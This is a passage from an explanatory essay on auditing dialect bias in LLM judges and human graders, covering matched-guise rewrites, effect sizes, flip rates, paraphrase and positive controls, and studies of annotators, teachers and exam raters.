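| Native | 2.3 | 1.7 | 0.997 | 0.963 | 57.1% |
| Non-native | 1.5 | 1.6 | 0.998 | 0.982 | 66.9% |
| High confidence | 0.8 | 3.2 | 0.999 | 0.965 | 80.2% |
| Low confidence | 13.6 | 0.7 | 0.998 | 0.895 | 71.9% |

The low-confidence version has 17 times as many hedges as the high-confidence one, so the rewriting clearly worked. But the low-confidence version is further from the original, with about nine times as many hedges, while the high-confidence version has about half as many. A gap between their scores could therefore come mostly from a dislike of heavy hedging, with little reward for confidence.

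The two dimensions also overlap. The native version contains more hedges than the non-native one, probably because its instructions asked for a wider range of them. If judges penalise hedging, the extra hedges would hide part of any preference for native English.

Embedding similarity barely reflects any of this. It is 0.998 for both the low-confidence and non-native versions, partly because nearly three quarters of the sentences are unchanged, which keeps the average high. Embeddings also mostly capture a passage's topic, which is the same in "The drug reduced deaths" and "The drug may have reduced deaths" even though the claims differ.

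AlignScore is more sensitive. It ranges from 0.895, for the low-confidence version, to 0.982. Removing the hedges and boosters from the low-confidence version raises its score to 0.935. Still, an average over a whole paper cannot show whether one important sentence has changed.

Some of the sample rewrites that Macharla Vasu and colleagues made from their own paper change its meaning. The original says that a rewrite "should preserve" the scientific content, while the high-confidence version says that it "preserves" it, which turns a requirement into a claim of success. Another high-confidence sample says that papers "invariably differ" in content, where the original says that they "also differ". The native version of a third passage changes "only 2.8%" to "a mere 2.8%", which sounds more dismissive. A careful reader would notice such changes quickly, but the researchers report no human check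 of the rewrites. It is also debatable whether anyone can change how confident a claim sounds without changing the claim.

### A worked example

Suppose an auditor wants to test how a landlord's LLM judge responds to tenants who write in AAE. The auditor starts with an SAE message:

"My manager often changes my shifts. She told me on Monday that I didn't have any hours this week, so I may be a few days late with the rent."

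A first attempt at the AAE guise might be:

"My manager be changing my shifts. She told me Monday I ain't have no hours this week, so I'ma be late with the rent!"

The second message sounds like a plausible translation, but it differs from the first in seven ways.

| SAE | AAE | Kind of difference |
|---|---|---|
| often changes | be changing | Marker: habitual *be* |
| on Monday | Monday | Accidental: speakers of both varieties drop *on* |
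| that I | I | Accidental: speakers of both varieties drop *that* |
| didn't have any | ain't have no | Marker: *ain't* for *didn't*, with a double negative |
| I may be | I'ma be | Marker, but also a change of meaning: a possibility has become a certainty |
| a few days late | late | Change of meaning: the delay no longer has a limit |
| full stop | exclamation mark | Accidental: the writer sounds more agitated |

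A judge that treats the second tenant more harshly could be responding quite reasonably to a definite and open-ended delay. The auditor can repair the pair by writing *might be* in both versions and undoing the other unwanted changes:

"My manager be changing my shifts. She told me on Monday that I ain't have no hours this week, so I might be a few days late with the rent."

Both messages now have 30 words and differ only in the two places where AAE grammar requires it. However, an AAE speaker might find that the repair makes the end of the message too stiff for its beginning, in which case the auditor should loosen the wording of both versions.

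### What the guises should pass

Before collecting ratings, an auditor should check that the two versions state the same facts. One way is to have a reader list the claims in each version separately and then compare the lists. The reader must know both varieties well, because even Philadelphia's court reporters often misunderstood AAE. LLMs can screen larger sets, but their results vary. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026), two models checked rewritten consumer complaints, and one flagged material changes in 3.3% of them while the other flagged 11.7%.

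The two versions in each pair should also be about equally long, since raters may take a longer answer for a more thorough one, though small differences are sometimes unavoidable. Comparing only the average lengths across the set can miss many unequal pairs, because their differences can cancel out.

Each version should sound natural to speakers of its variety. The best test is to mix the guises with authentic texts and ask speakers to judge them all without knowing which is which, as Sandoval and colleagues did. The SAE version needs this test too, since the translations of AAE tweets were stilted.

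Finally, readers should recognise the marker as intended. Researchers can check this by asking a separate set of readers to guess the writer's background, as the Stanford students did with Baugh's voice. If these readers can't tell the versions apart, finding no rating gap is weak evidence of how raters would treat the group the marker is meant to signal. Adding more dialect features makes a guise easier to recognise but can make it unnatural, so researchers should test recognition and naturalness on the same final texts.

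The peer-review study shows why measuring the style is not enough. The native versions had a more varied vocabulary, with a diversity score of 63.9 against 58.0 for the non-native ones. When told to give weight to style, four of the six LLM judges significantly favoured the native versions, so those four could detect a difference. But they may have treated it only as better writing, without associating it with native speakers.

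## Measuring the gap and separating it from noise

Any average of a limited number of ratings depends partly on chance, so an auditor has to estimate both the gap and how large a gap could appear if the marker made no difference.

### Four summaries of the same differences

Suppose three judges each give a mark out of 10 to the SAE and AAE versions of ten essays. For each essay, the auditor subtracts the AAE mark from the SAE mark, so a positive difference is a penalty for AAE.

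| Judge | Differences on the ten essays | Signed gap | Standard deviation of differences | Paired *d* | Mean absolute gap | Essays marked lower in AAE / in SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | nine of +1, one of 0 | 0.9 | 0.32 | 2.85 | 0.9 | 9 / 0 |
| Harsh but erratic | +4, +3, +3, +2, +2, +1, +1, 0, −1, −1 | 1.4 | 1.71 | 0.82 | 1.8 | 7 / 2 |
| Erratic, no preference | +2, +1, +1, 0, 0, 0, 0, −1, −1, −2 | 0.0 | 1.15 | 0.00 | 0.8 | 3 / 3 |

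The *signed gap* is the average difference. It is measured in marks, so a teacher can easily see what it means for a student. The harsh judge scores AAE writers 1.4 marks lower on average. The standard error measures how much this estimate would vary from one sample of essays to another. It is the standard deviation of the differences divided by the square root of the number of pairs, which here is 1.71/√10, or 0.54 marks. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 2.6 marks, so ten essays are enough to suggest a penalty but too few to estimate its size precisely.

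The *paired Cohen's d* is the signed gap divided by the standard deviation of the differences. *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* (Lakens, 2013) shows that it also equals the *t* statistic divided by the square root of the number of pairs. It measures how consistent the gap is from essay to essay. *A case against default effect sizes in sport and exercise science* classes it as a signal-to-noise measure. The harsh judge has a larger gap than the consistent judge but a much smaller *d*.

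The *mean absolute gap* ignores the signs of the differences, so it is almost the same for the judge with no preference (0.8) as for the consistent judge (0.9).

The *sign test* uses only the sign of each difference. It leaves out ties and tests whether the remaining pairs favour one guise more often than chance would predict. If neither guise were favoured, nine out of nine pairs would point the same way 0.4% of the time, and a split at least as uneven as seven to two would occur 18% of the time. A *t*-test on the harsh judge's marks gives a probability of about 3% because it uses the size of the differences, while the sign test treats a loss of four marks like a loss of one. The sign test's advantage is that a single freak mark can't make its result significant.

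### What a paired *d* of 4.25 means

*Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (Jadhav, Danve and Shaw, 2026) reports that one LLM judge marked essays 1.90 points lower on a ten-point scale when they were in informal language, with a paired *d* of 4.25. A common rule of thumb treats any *d* above 0.8 as large, so a reader could take this penalty to be about five times the size of a large one.

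The *d* is high because the judge took off almost the same amount every time. Dividing 1.90 by 4.25 gives a standard deviation of 0.45 points. There were 20 essays and the marks were whole numbers, so only two sets of differences fit the published figures. Either 19 essays lost two points and one lost nothing, or 16 lost two points, three lost one and one lost three.

Ranking penalties by *d* can therefore put them in the wrong order. In the same study, a second judge took 0.90 points off essays with non-native phrasing (*d* = 2.92), while the first took off 1.35 (*d* = 2.30). The second judge's *d* is larger because its deductions varied less. It took exactly one point off 18 essays and nothing off the other two. A judge that took exactly a tenth of a point off every essay would have an infinite *d*.

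The paired *d* is also not comparable with the *d* of 0.99 that Fuertes and colleagues found for the effect of accents on status. Their figure divides the difference by the standard deviation of the ratings themselves. If the ratings vary equally in both guises, the two standard deviations are related by a formula that Lakens gives in a more general form:

Standard deviation of differences = standard deviation of ratings × √(2 × (1 − *r*))

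Here *r* is the correlation between the two ratings of the same content. The two versions of *d* are equal when *r* is 0.5. If the essay marks had a standard deviation of 1 in each guise and a correlation of 0.9, the differences would have a standard deviation of 0.45, and the same gap of 1.90 points would give an ordinary *d* of 1.90 and a paired *d* of 4.25. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, notes that the paired version has no established benchmarks for small, medium and large effects. Auditors can still use it to work out how many pairs they need. Detecting a paired *d* of 0.2 four times out of five takes about 200 pairs.

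### Absolute gaps and flip rates

In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) also report the mean absolute gap between the ratings of AAE and SAE tweets, because positive and negative differences cancel in a signed average. This gap was above zero for all three models on every trait, which they interpret as evidence of persistent dialect bias.

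Even an unbiased judge has a positive mean absolute gap, unless its ratings never vary. Suppose its marks for an unchanged text vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.5. The difference between two independent marks then has a standard deviation of 0.5 × √2, or about 0.71. If the differences follow a bell curve centred on zero, the mean absolute gap is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times that standard deviation, which is about 0.56 marks. Marking more essays won't reduce it. The mean signed gap does approach zero as more essays are marked, and over 500 pairs its standard error from run noise alone is 0.71/√500, or about 0.03.

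The mean absolute gap also changes little when there is a real, moderate bias. If this judge took 0.3 marks off every AAE essay, its mean absolute gap would rise only from 0.56 to 0.61, but its signed gap would be 0.3, more than nine times its standard error.

The same problem affects comparisons of a model's performance across groups. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) shows that several common measures of the gap are too high on average, because random variation within each group makes the groups look further apart. Developers who rely on these measures may give up more accuracy than necessary to remove a disparity that is partly noise.

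Kondapally and colleagues reduced this noise by running each prompt five times and taking the most common rating, though that doesn't remove it entirely. The signed differences, which were significant for nearly all traits and favoured SAE, are better evidence for their conclusion that the models disfavour AAE. To interpret a mean absolute gap, an auditor needs to compare it with the same figure for two runs of a single guise.

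For yes-or-no decisions, the equivalent of the mean absolute gap is the flip rate, the share of pairs in which the two guises receive different decisions. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured how often decisions flip when the case stays the same. They gave language models sixteen invented medical cases and repeated each one up to ten times. Their main model made a different decision in 8.7% of comparisons between runs. The figure was 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care but 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs, a decision for which the researchers had given no criteria. Across six models, the overall rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%, and neither a model's size nor its maker predicted it.

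Auditors often try to avoid this variation by setting the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to zero. This eliminated inconsistent answers in three of four models the researchers ran on their own computer. But a model they used through an online service still gave inconsistent answers in 2.3% of comparisons, probably because such services process many users' requests together, which can slightly change how calculations are rounded. Testing at zero can also mislead auditors if the deployed system uses a higher temperature, because they are then testing a different system.

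Bellibatlu and colleagues also show why flip rates are poor at detecting bias. Suppose a judge approves an application 50% of the time in AAE and 60% of the time in SAE. Two AAE runs disagree 50% of the time (2 × 0.5 × 0.5) and two SAE runs 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), so the average baseline is 49%. An AAE run and an SAE run disagree 50% of the time, which is the flip rate. The expected flip rate equals the average of the two baselines plus the square of the difference in approval rates, here 0.1² = 0.01. A gap of ten percentage points, which would matter a great deal to applicants, therefore raises the flip rate by only one point. An auditor who measured the baseline only in AAE would see no increase at all, because that baseline is also 50%.

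They recommend testing the direction of the flips with McNemar's test, which for yes-or-no decisions is the same as the sign test. The test needs a reasonable number of flips. If there are only four and all of them favour SAE, the probability of a split that lopsided in either direction by chance is still 12.5%.

### Items and raters

The standard error of 0.03 is valid only if the 500 pairs are independent. But if ten teachers each mark the same 50 essays in both guises, the 500 pairs come from only 50 essays and ten people. An odd phrase in one rewrite will affect ten of the differences, and a teacher who dislikes AAE will affect fifty.

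A mixed-effects model takes this into account. In its simplest form, it is:

Rating = average + gap × guise + item + rater + error

Guise is 1 for SAE and 0 for AAE. The item term represents how good an essay is compared with the others, and the rater term represents how generous a teacher is. With these terms, the auditor can use data in which not every teacher has marked every essay. However, the model still treats the gap as the same for every essay and every teacher. In Preston's study, listeners rated one speaker as more intelligent in English and another as more intelligent in French. To allow for such differences, the auditor adds terms that let the gap vary between items and between raters.

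Without these extra terms, the confidence interval can be far too narrow, especially for LLM judges, which can mark a few texts thousands of times. Suppose the true gap varies between essays with a standard deviation of 0.5 marks. An audit with 20 essays then has a standard error of at least 0.5/√20, or about 0.11, even if the judge marks each essay a thousand times. Repeated runs make the estimate more precise for those 20 essays, but not for essays in general.

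In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) used mixed-effects models in a name-only audit of five LLM judges in hiring, lending and medical triage. The judges received 40,726 requests, but the researchers created these by combining only twelve applications per field with 40 pairs of names. They included terms for the application and the name pair in their models and checked whether leaving out any single application or name pair changed the results, but their hiring results still depend on twelve CVs.

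They also planned 36 comparisons. If there were no real gaps, testing each at the usual 5% level would still produce about two significant results. They therefore applied a correction that requires stronger evidence when there are many tests, and none of the 36 comparisons was significant under it.

### Paraphrase and positive controls

Repeated runs show how much a judge's marks vary when the text stays the same. But the guises are different texts, and a judge's marks may shift with any change of wording. A paraphrase control measures that shift by adding a second rewrite in the same guise.

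Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, show how much a paraphrase control can change the interpretation of a result. Swapping the patients' gender in 919 medical exam questions changed 14.9% of a language model's answers, while paraphrasing one sentence and leaving the gender alone changed 14.1%. They also reanalysed a study that had found language models sensitive to patients' gender and writing style. Against a paraphrase control, only five of 120 tests were significant, and all five involved exaggerated, emotional language and the smaller of two models.

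Repeated runs of the same text were not an adequate substitute for a paraphrase control. Of 24 combinations of model, question and rewrite, 14 produced more variation than repeated runs, but 12 of those 14 didn't produce more than the paraphrase control.

The paraphrase has to change about as much of the text as the guise does. As Yang and colleagues went from altering 5% of the words and word fragments in a paraphrase to altering 60%, the flip rate on one question rose from 6% to 14%. A dialect rewrite can affect every sentence, so replacing a couple of synonyms would be too weak a control. But a paraphrase that accidentally changes the meaning makes the control too strict and can hide a real effect.

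Paraphrase noise affects a signed gap differently. If rewording raises some marks and lowers others, the changes largely cancel, and the main effect is a wider confidence interval. In the earlier example, if each rewrite adds variation with a standard deviation of 0.5 marks, the standard error over 500 pairs rises from 0.03 to about 0.045. Rewriting that shifts every text in the same direction, for instance by making it more formal, is a more serious problem. Comparing the original with a paraphrase in the same dialect can reveal such a shift.

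A real bias can barely affect the flip rate and still show up in a signed measure. Yang and colleagues asked a model whether the subjects of 4,472 short biographies were professors or nurses. Swapping the subject's gender flipped the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did. But changing a man to a woman consistently lowered the probability the model gave to "professor", usually by too little to change its answer.

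Some audits insert a single word instead of rewriting the text, so a paraphrase is a poor control for them. *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing* (2026) uses a placebo word, "standing", where other versions have "White" or "Black". In one test with five models, inserting "Black" raised an accuracy score (on a scale from 0 to 1) by 0.102 on average, while inserting "standing" lowered it by 0.008. The effect of "Black" therefore can't be explained by the mere addition of a word.

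A positive control guards against the opposite mistake, where an audit finds no gap because the judge ignores most of the text or gives nearly everyone the same mark. The auditor changes something that should affect the rating and checks that the rating changes. Yang and colleagues asked a model whether each patient was male, and swapping the gender flipped 87% of its answers, so their method could detect a strong effect.

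A test that detects a strong effect may still miss a weak one. To check for this, Vohra and Ravikiran added disparities of known size to the rankings of triage patients. When they added a disparity of 0.50 ranking positions, their analysis recovered 0.48. When they added 0.10, it recovered 0.08, but with a confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.22, so the audit could have missed a real disparity of that size.

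### Showing that a gap is small

If a gap is not statistically significant, there may be no bias, or the test may have been too small to find it. Lakens found the words "no effect" in 108 articles in a psychology journal, almost all of which based the claim on a non-significant result.

An equivalence test can provide positive evidence that a gap is small. Before collecting data, the auditor chooses the smallest gap that would matter, say 0.2 marks in either direction. The auditor then tests whether the data rule out a gap of +0.2 or higher, and separately whether they rule out a gap of −0.2 or lower. If both tests succeed at the 5% level, the gap is equivalent to zero for practical purposes. Checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between the two bounds gives the same result. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test leaves 5% at one end.

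Suppose two audits each find a gap of 0.05 marks, and the differences within pairs have a standard deviation of 0.71, as in the earlier example. With 500 pairs, the 90% interval runs from just below 0 to 0.10, well within the bounds. With 20 pairs, it runs from −0.22 to 0.32, so a gap large enough to matter remains possible. Neither gap is significantly different from zero at the usual 5% level, but only the larger audit supports a claim of little bias.

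A gap can also be both statistically significant and equivalent to zero. If the larger audit had found a gap of 0.10 marks, its 95% interval would run from 0.04 to 0.16. The penalty would almost certainly be real, but smaller than the minimum the auditor had decided would matter.

Vohra and Ravikiran took their bounds from an earlier study of charitable aid that found language models rated Black applicants 0.090 points higher than white ones. In their own hiring test, the difference was 0.047 points on a five-point scale, and they could rule out anything above 0.084, which narrowly excludes an effect as large as the published one. In a separate test where the judges ranked applicants, the bound was 0.067 positions. They could rule out a penalty of more than 0.052 positions for hiring. For lending and triage, they could rule out only penalties above 0.132 and 0.232, both larger than the bound,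 so those results are inconclusive.

The outcome depends heavily on the bounds. An auditor who sets them after seeing the data can always make them wide enough for the gap to pass.

### A controlled audit of complaint decisions

Priest's audit of consumer complaints combines most of these safeguards. It used complaints about banks and other financial firms from a public US government database. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini each rewrote every complaint in 36 guises, with instructions to preserve every fact. The guises covered every combination of two ages, three types of place, two levels of education and three levels of socioeconomic status. They are LLM imitations of how, say, an older, rural, college-educated person on a low income writes, so they don't directly show how the systems treat real people from these groups.

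Three systems then judged whether each complaint deserved no action, a non-monetary remedy such as a corrected record, or money. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini each judged their own rewrites. The third system, Jev, judged both sets and gave a probability for each option instead of a single answer. To measure other sources of variation, Priest had Jev score 1,000 unchanged texts twice and every text with the three options in all six orders.

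Priest first explored 2,000 complaints, then wrote down the main hypotheses and the analysis before generating any rewrites of another 1,000. The confirmatory analysis ran once, on the 72,000 texts from these held-out complaints. Committing to a plan in advance, called pre-registration, prevents a researcher from trying many comparisons and reporting only the striking ones. Later pre-registrations covered the positive controls, the fact audit and a trial of rewriting every complaint in one standard style. The equivalence bounds and the analysis of variance came after the main results, and the paper labels them as later additions.

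Complaints in older, college-educated and higher-status styles received slightly more generous remedies, while the type of place made no detectable difference. The largest gap in the rate of monetary remedies was GPT-4o-mini's education gap, at 0.47 percentage points (95% interval 0.08 to 0.83). The education gap was larger when the style was easy to recognise. On a scale from 0 (no action) to 2 (money), the college-educated style gained 0.053 when Jev could identify the intended level of education and 0.009 when it could not.

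Every gap on the held-out complaints was equivalent to zero within a bound of one percentage point. But Priest chose that bound after seeing the results. GPT-4o-mini awarded money for only 8.6% of the rewrites, so a gap of one point would be more than a tenth of its award rate. When Priest pooled these complaints with the 2,000 exploratory ones, GPT-4o-mini's gap between high and low socioeconomic status was 0.84 points, with an interval that reached 1.11, so the true gap could exceed the bound. The prompt also stated that only about 3% of complaints end in compensation, and the gaps might differ without that information.

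For the positive controls, GPT-4o-mini edited 200 of the complaints. One edit added a documented bank error that had cost the writer a specific sum, and another made the problem the writer's own fault. The difference in outcome between these two versions was 49 times the largest style gap for GPT-4o-mini, 75 times for Jev and 387 times for GPT-5-mini, so the small style gaps can't be due to the systems being insensitive to the complaints' content. The ratios aren't precise measures of fairness, because they depend on how drastic the edits were and can be enormous when the style gap is tiny. The edits also changed more than the facts. For example, shifting the blame to the writer made the complaint seem less confident and coherent.

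### Small gaps and unstable decisions

Although the average gaps were small, two versions of the same complaint received different decisions about money 3.8% of the time from GPT-4o-mini and 6.3% of the time from GPT-5-mini. For Jev, Priest treated the complaints with the highest probability of money as awards, matching the number each GPT model had made. Jev's decisions then differed between two versions 2.6% or 3.3% of the time, depending on the set of rewrites. Comparing all 36 guises gives more chances for decisions to differ, and GPT-5-mini awarded money to some versions but not others for 22.9% of complaints.

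A small gap can coexist with frequent disagreements because disagreements in opposite directions cancel out in the gap but add up in the disagreement rate. Suppose 38 of 1,000 complaints receive different decisions in two styles. If 21 of them favour the college-educated style and 17 the high-school style, the disagreement rate is 3.8% but the gap is only 0.4 percentage points. If all 38 favoured the college-educated style, the gap would be 3.8 points. The gap can therefore be as large as the disagreement rate or as small as zero.

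Jev's probabilities give a better idea of where the instability comes from. The table shows how much probability moved between remedies, on average, when different things about the text or question changed.

| Comparison | Probability that moved between remedies |
|---|---|
| Same text, scored twice | 2.1 percentage points |
| Same text, remedies in reverse order | 5.8 |
| Same guise, one rewrite by each model | 9.1 |
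| Different guises, one rewrite by each model | 9.2 |

Changing both the guise and the rewriting model had almost the same effect as changing the model alone. Without the paraphrase control in the third row, an auditor could have attributed the whole 9.2 points to the writer's apparent background.

Priest also divided up the variation between versions of the same complaint. Guise effects that appeared in both models' rewrites explained an estimated 1.6% of it. Most of these effects were specific to particular complaints, and only 0.04% of the variation came from guises doing better or worse across complaints, which produces a group gap. The choice of rewriting model explained about 47% and tended to shift all 36 versions of a complaint together. The order of the remedies and random variation explained about 12%.

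Most of the remaining 39% is probably accidental differences in wording, but some could be effects of a guise that appeared in only one model's rewrites. Each model wrote only one version per guise, so the design cannot separate the two. The 1.6% therefore estimates only the style effects that both sets of rewrites share, and the total effect of style may be larger.

The 47% is a warning against having one model write all the SAE versions and another all the AAE versions.

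The same breakdown explains why some obvious remedies for instability do little. Averaging Jev's probabilities over all six orders reduced disagreement about money only from 3.3% to 3.2%, because most of the variation comes from the wording. In Bellibatlu and colleagues' medical cases, the text never changed and all the instability came from repeated runs. A majority vote over five runs removed 39% of it, but cases where the model's answers were evenly split remained unpredictable.

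### Did the rewrites keep the facts?

Some disagreements would be justified if the rewriting models had changed the complaints' facts, so two other models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.2, compared the originals with their rewrites without access to the three systems' decisions. They checked all 36 versions of 40 complaints and flagged a rewrite if a changed fact might reasonably lead a careful complaints handler to a different decision. After weighting to represent the full set of complaints, Claude flagged 3.3% of rewrites and GPT-5.2 flagged 11.7%, the figures given earlier. The changes mostly concerned sums of money, who was responsible, how certain the writer was, and the events or parties involved.

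The two auditors gave the same verdict on 84.5% of the rewrites, but because both passed the great majority, they would have agreed on about 82% by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.16, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. After weighting, at least one auditor flagged 13.2% of the rewrites, but both flagged only 1.8%.

This poor agreement is surprising because both auditors had passed a positive control, flagging at least 98% of the edits that deliberately strengthened or weakened a complaint. Obvious changes are evidently much easier to judge than subtle ones, such as the change from "they overcharged me" to "I think they overcharged me", which may or may not make the complaint materially weaker. No person checked the auditors' verdicts on the rewrites, so the true error rate is unknown and could lie outside the range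 of the two estimates.

Priest then excluded every rewrite that either auditor had flagged or in which a dollar amount had changed. GPT-4o-mini's answers about money still differed in 4.7% of pairs, compared with 5.0% before the exclusions, so detected errors account for little of its instability. For Jev, the rate fell from 3.3% to 3.0%, but the estimate is imprecise enough that changed facts could account for up to 45% of the pairs with differing answers. Excluding the flagged rewrites barely changed the gaps between groups.

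## Auditing annotators, teachers and peer reviewers

Priest's complaints went only to AI systems. People are harder to test, because they remember what they have read and auditors seldom have access to them at work. Perhaps for these reasons, very few researchers have run a full matched-guise experiment on people as they label data, mark exams or review papers. The studies that come closest hold different things constant, so they leave different alternative explanations open.

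### Abuse labels on real tweets

*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) examined two collections of tweets, one of about 25,000 and the other of about 100,000, that crowd workers had labelled for abusive language. A program used each tweet's words to estimate the probability that it was in AAE. This probability correlated with the label "offensive" in the first collection (*r* = 0.42) and with "abusive" in the second (*r* = 0.35). Classifiers trained on the labels reproduced the pattern. The classifier trained on the first collection wrongly marked as offensive 46% of the AAE tweets that annotators had not called offensive, compared with 9% of such tweets in English associated with white users.

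These correlations come from different tweets by different people, so the AAE tweets may simply have contained more abuse. Sap and colleagues assume that the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect than in another. That seems reasonable for Twitter as a whole, but neither collection was a random sample. The first came from a search for terms in a hate speech database, which included words with harmless everyday meanings, such as *bird* and *yankees*. If tweets about birds and baseball were mostly in SAE, the search would have made SAE look less offensive.

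The paper's opening example is a better comparison. In AAE, *his ass* can mean "him". Perspective, a toxicity detector from Google's parent company, gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" 95%. This is a matched pair, but a classifier rated it rather than human annotators, and the paper shows only two such pairs.

### Telling annotators the dialect

Instead, Sap and colleagues kept the tweets the same and varied the information shown with them. They collected five annotations for each of 1,351 tweets in each of three conditions, with different workers in each condition. In the control condition, 110 workers saw only the tweet. In the second, 143 workers also saw the dialect the program had detected. In the third, 81 workers saw the tweet and its author's likely race, inferred from the dialect. Workers answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" to whether each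 tweet offended them and whether it could offend anyone. The table gives the share of "yes" answers for AAE tweets.

| Information shown | Offensive to me | Could offend anyone |
|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 26.9% | 42.5% |
| Tweet and dialect | 23.2% | 33.1% |
| Tweet and author's likely race | 18.0% | 30.1% |

Both kinds of information significantly lowered ratings of whether a tweet could offend anyone, but only the author's race significantly lowered ratings of personal offence. The tests may overstate significance, because a *t*-test treats ratings by the same person as independent, and 81 people supplied all the ratings in the race condition.

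Besides giving workers a label, the instructions in both informed conditions explained that certain words are usually less toxic when members of a minority use them, and gave examples that are harmless in AAE or when Black people say them. Workers may have given lower ratings because they had learned something about AAE, or because they could see which answer the researchers wanted. Either effect would help a company that wants fewer false accusations of abuse, but only the first would show that workers had misunderstood the tweets.

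Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, conclude from the experiment that part of the problem lies in annotation rather than in the text. That is plausible, but the experiment can't establish it without SAE versions of the same tweets. Suppose workers who saw only the tweet would have said 30% of the SAE versions could offend anyone. The AAE wording would then have raised that figure by about 12 percentage points, and naming the tweet authors' race would have removed the increase. If the figure for the SAE versions had been 42%, the AAE wording would have made almost no difference, and naming the race would have made workers more lenient towards Black authors.

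### What annotators believe

In a follow-up, *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts for how offensive and how racist they were, then measured their political views and other beliefs. Five of the posts were in AAE, without swearing or hostility towards Black people. Annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated these five posts as slightly more racist (*r* = 0.089), but the correlation accounts for less than 1% of the variation in ratings. No belief or identity significantly predicted how offensive annotators found these posts.

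The researchers had expected white annotators to find the AAE posts more offensive than Black annotators did, but the difference was not significant (*d* = 0.14). This is weak evidence that the two groups agree, because only about 83 annotators (13%) were Black, which makes the 95% interval wide (roughly −0.09 to 0.37). Even if the groups did agree, they could share the same bias.

A second study in the same paper was closer to ordinary annotation. In it, 173 annotators rated 571 posts, 270 of them in AAE. Two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black annotators rated each post. Conservatives rated the AAE posts as more offensive and more racist, and people with more traditional values rated them as more offensive. However, these posts could contain swearing. In the first study, conservatives and traditionalists had also rated posts with swearing but no AAE more harshly, so they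 may have been reacting to the swearing here too.

Collecting ratings of SAE versions of the posts would separate the two explanations. If conservatives are stricter about informal posts in general, they will rate both versions of a post more harshly than liberals do, but the gap between their two ratings will be no larger. If they object to AAE in particular, their gap will be larger. The published ratings show who rates AAE posts as highly offensive, but not who would rate the same posts as less offensive in SAE.

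### One essay, two names

In *Experimental Evidence on Teachers' Racial Bias in Student Evaluation* (Quinn, 2020), 1,549 American teachers graded a short piece about a child's weekend, supposedly written by a second-grade boy. Half read a version that called the boy's brother Dashawn, a name that suggests a Black family, and half read one that called him Connor. The wording was otherwise identical. The study is closer to a name-only audit than to a test of dialect, but it has the control that the annotation studies lack.

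Teachers first rated the writing on a seven-point scale from "far below grade level" to "far above grade level", with no explanation of what each level required. Of those who read about Dashawn, 30.6% rated it at grade level or above, compared with 35.3% of those who read about Connor. The teachers then used a four-point rubric that asked only how well the child recounted an event. One of the top two ratings was given by 36.4% of those who read about Dashawn and 37.0% of those who read about Connor.

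The experiment is too small to show that the rubric removed the bias. With about 775 teachers per version, the 95% interval for the rubric gap of 0.6 percentage points runs from roughly −4 to +5, which includes the original gap of 4.7. Quinn (2021) also acknowledges that the two scales differed in length. All the teachers used the vague scale first, and the rubric covered a narrower aspect of the writing, so the smaller gap may not be due to the rubric's clearer criteria.

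In exploratory comparisons, white teachers showed a gap of 8 points on the vague scale, while teachers of colour showed no evidence of one. The gap was unrelated to teachers' racial attitudes, whether measured by self-report or by a timed test of how readily they associated each race with competence. Only 675 teachers produced valid scores on the timed test, so the study could have missed a modest relationship. Still, the result is a reason for employers to test the grading directly rather than assume that graders who pass an attitude test will grade fairly.

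### Hidden essays in a real exam

The study closest to a hidden audit at work took place in Georgia, where university students had to pass a one-hour essay exam to continue their studies. In *Linguistic Discrimination in Writing Assessment*, Johnson and VanBrackle (2012) took three old exam essays, one that had failed, one that had passed and one that had passed with distinction. They corrected the surface errors and made three versions of each essay, each with eight new errors. One version had features typical of AAE, such as *hisself*, another had errors typical of people learning English as a second language (ESL), such as missing articles, and the third had errors typical of SAE writers, such as misspellings and comma splices.

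The exam's administrator mixed the nine essays into the normal online marking. The raters, who earned $1.25 per essay, did not know that some essays belonged to a study, so they had no reason to behave differently from usual. All versions of an essay were in the same handwriting.

After the researchers merged repeated ratings by the same person, 358 ratings remained. For the middle essay, the odds of failing were 6.1 times as high with AAE features as with SAE errors, and 7.6 times as high as with ESL errors. For the best essay, they were 9.1 times as high as with SAE errors and 4.2 times as high as with ESL errors. For the weakest essay, they were about twice as high as with SAE errors and 4.2 times as high as with ESL errors, but Johnson and VanBrackle do not list the difference from SAE errors among the significant ones.

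They describe these ratios as showing how many times as likely an essay was to fail, which exaggerates the effect. Odds are the chance of failing divided by the chance of passing. If 30% of raters failed an SAE version, odds 6.1 times as high would mean that 72% failed the AAE version, which is 2.4 times as many and still a very large penalty.

The comparison with SAE errors isn't entirely fair, because some of those errors are trivial. They include unnecessary commas and a sentence that ends with a preposition, which many readers wouldn't consider an error. The AAE example *The individual have to want it* is much more noticeable. The ESL versions are a better comparison, since *You should this time use wisely* is at least as noticeable as most of the AAE features, yet raters were far more forgiving of the ESL versions. They may have made allowances for people still learning English while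 regarding AAE as carelessness by native speakers.

Johnson and VanBrackle didn't include the fully corrected essays, so their results compare three kinds of departure from the standard but don't show how much AAE lowers a writer's score relative to error-free SAE. They also used only three essays. The instructions asked raters for a general impression but told them to count serious grammatical errors against an essay, so some penalty for non-standard grammar was expected. But nothing in the instructions explains why eight AAE features should count for more than eight ESL errors.

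In 72 cases, a rater marked the same version of an essay more than once, and in 12 of them (17%) the marks differed. Human raters are therefore inconsistent too, and an auditor who compares one person's marks for two guises needs to allow for that.

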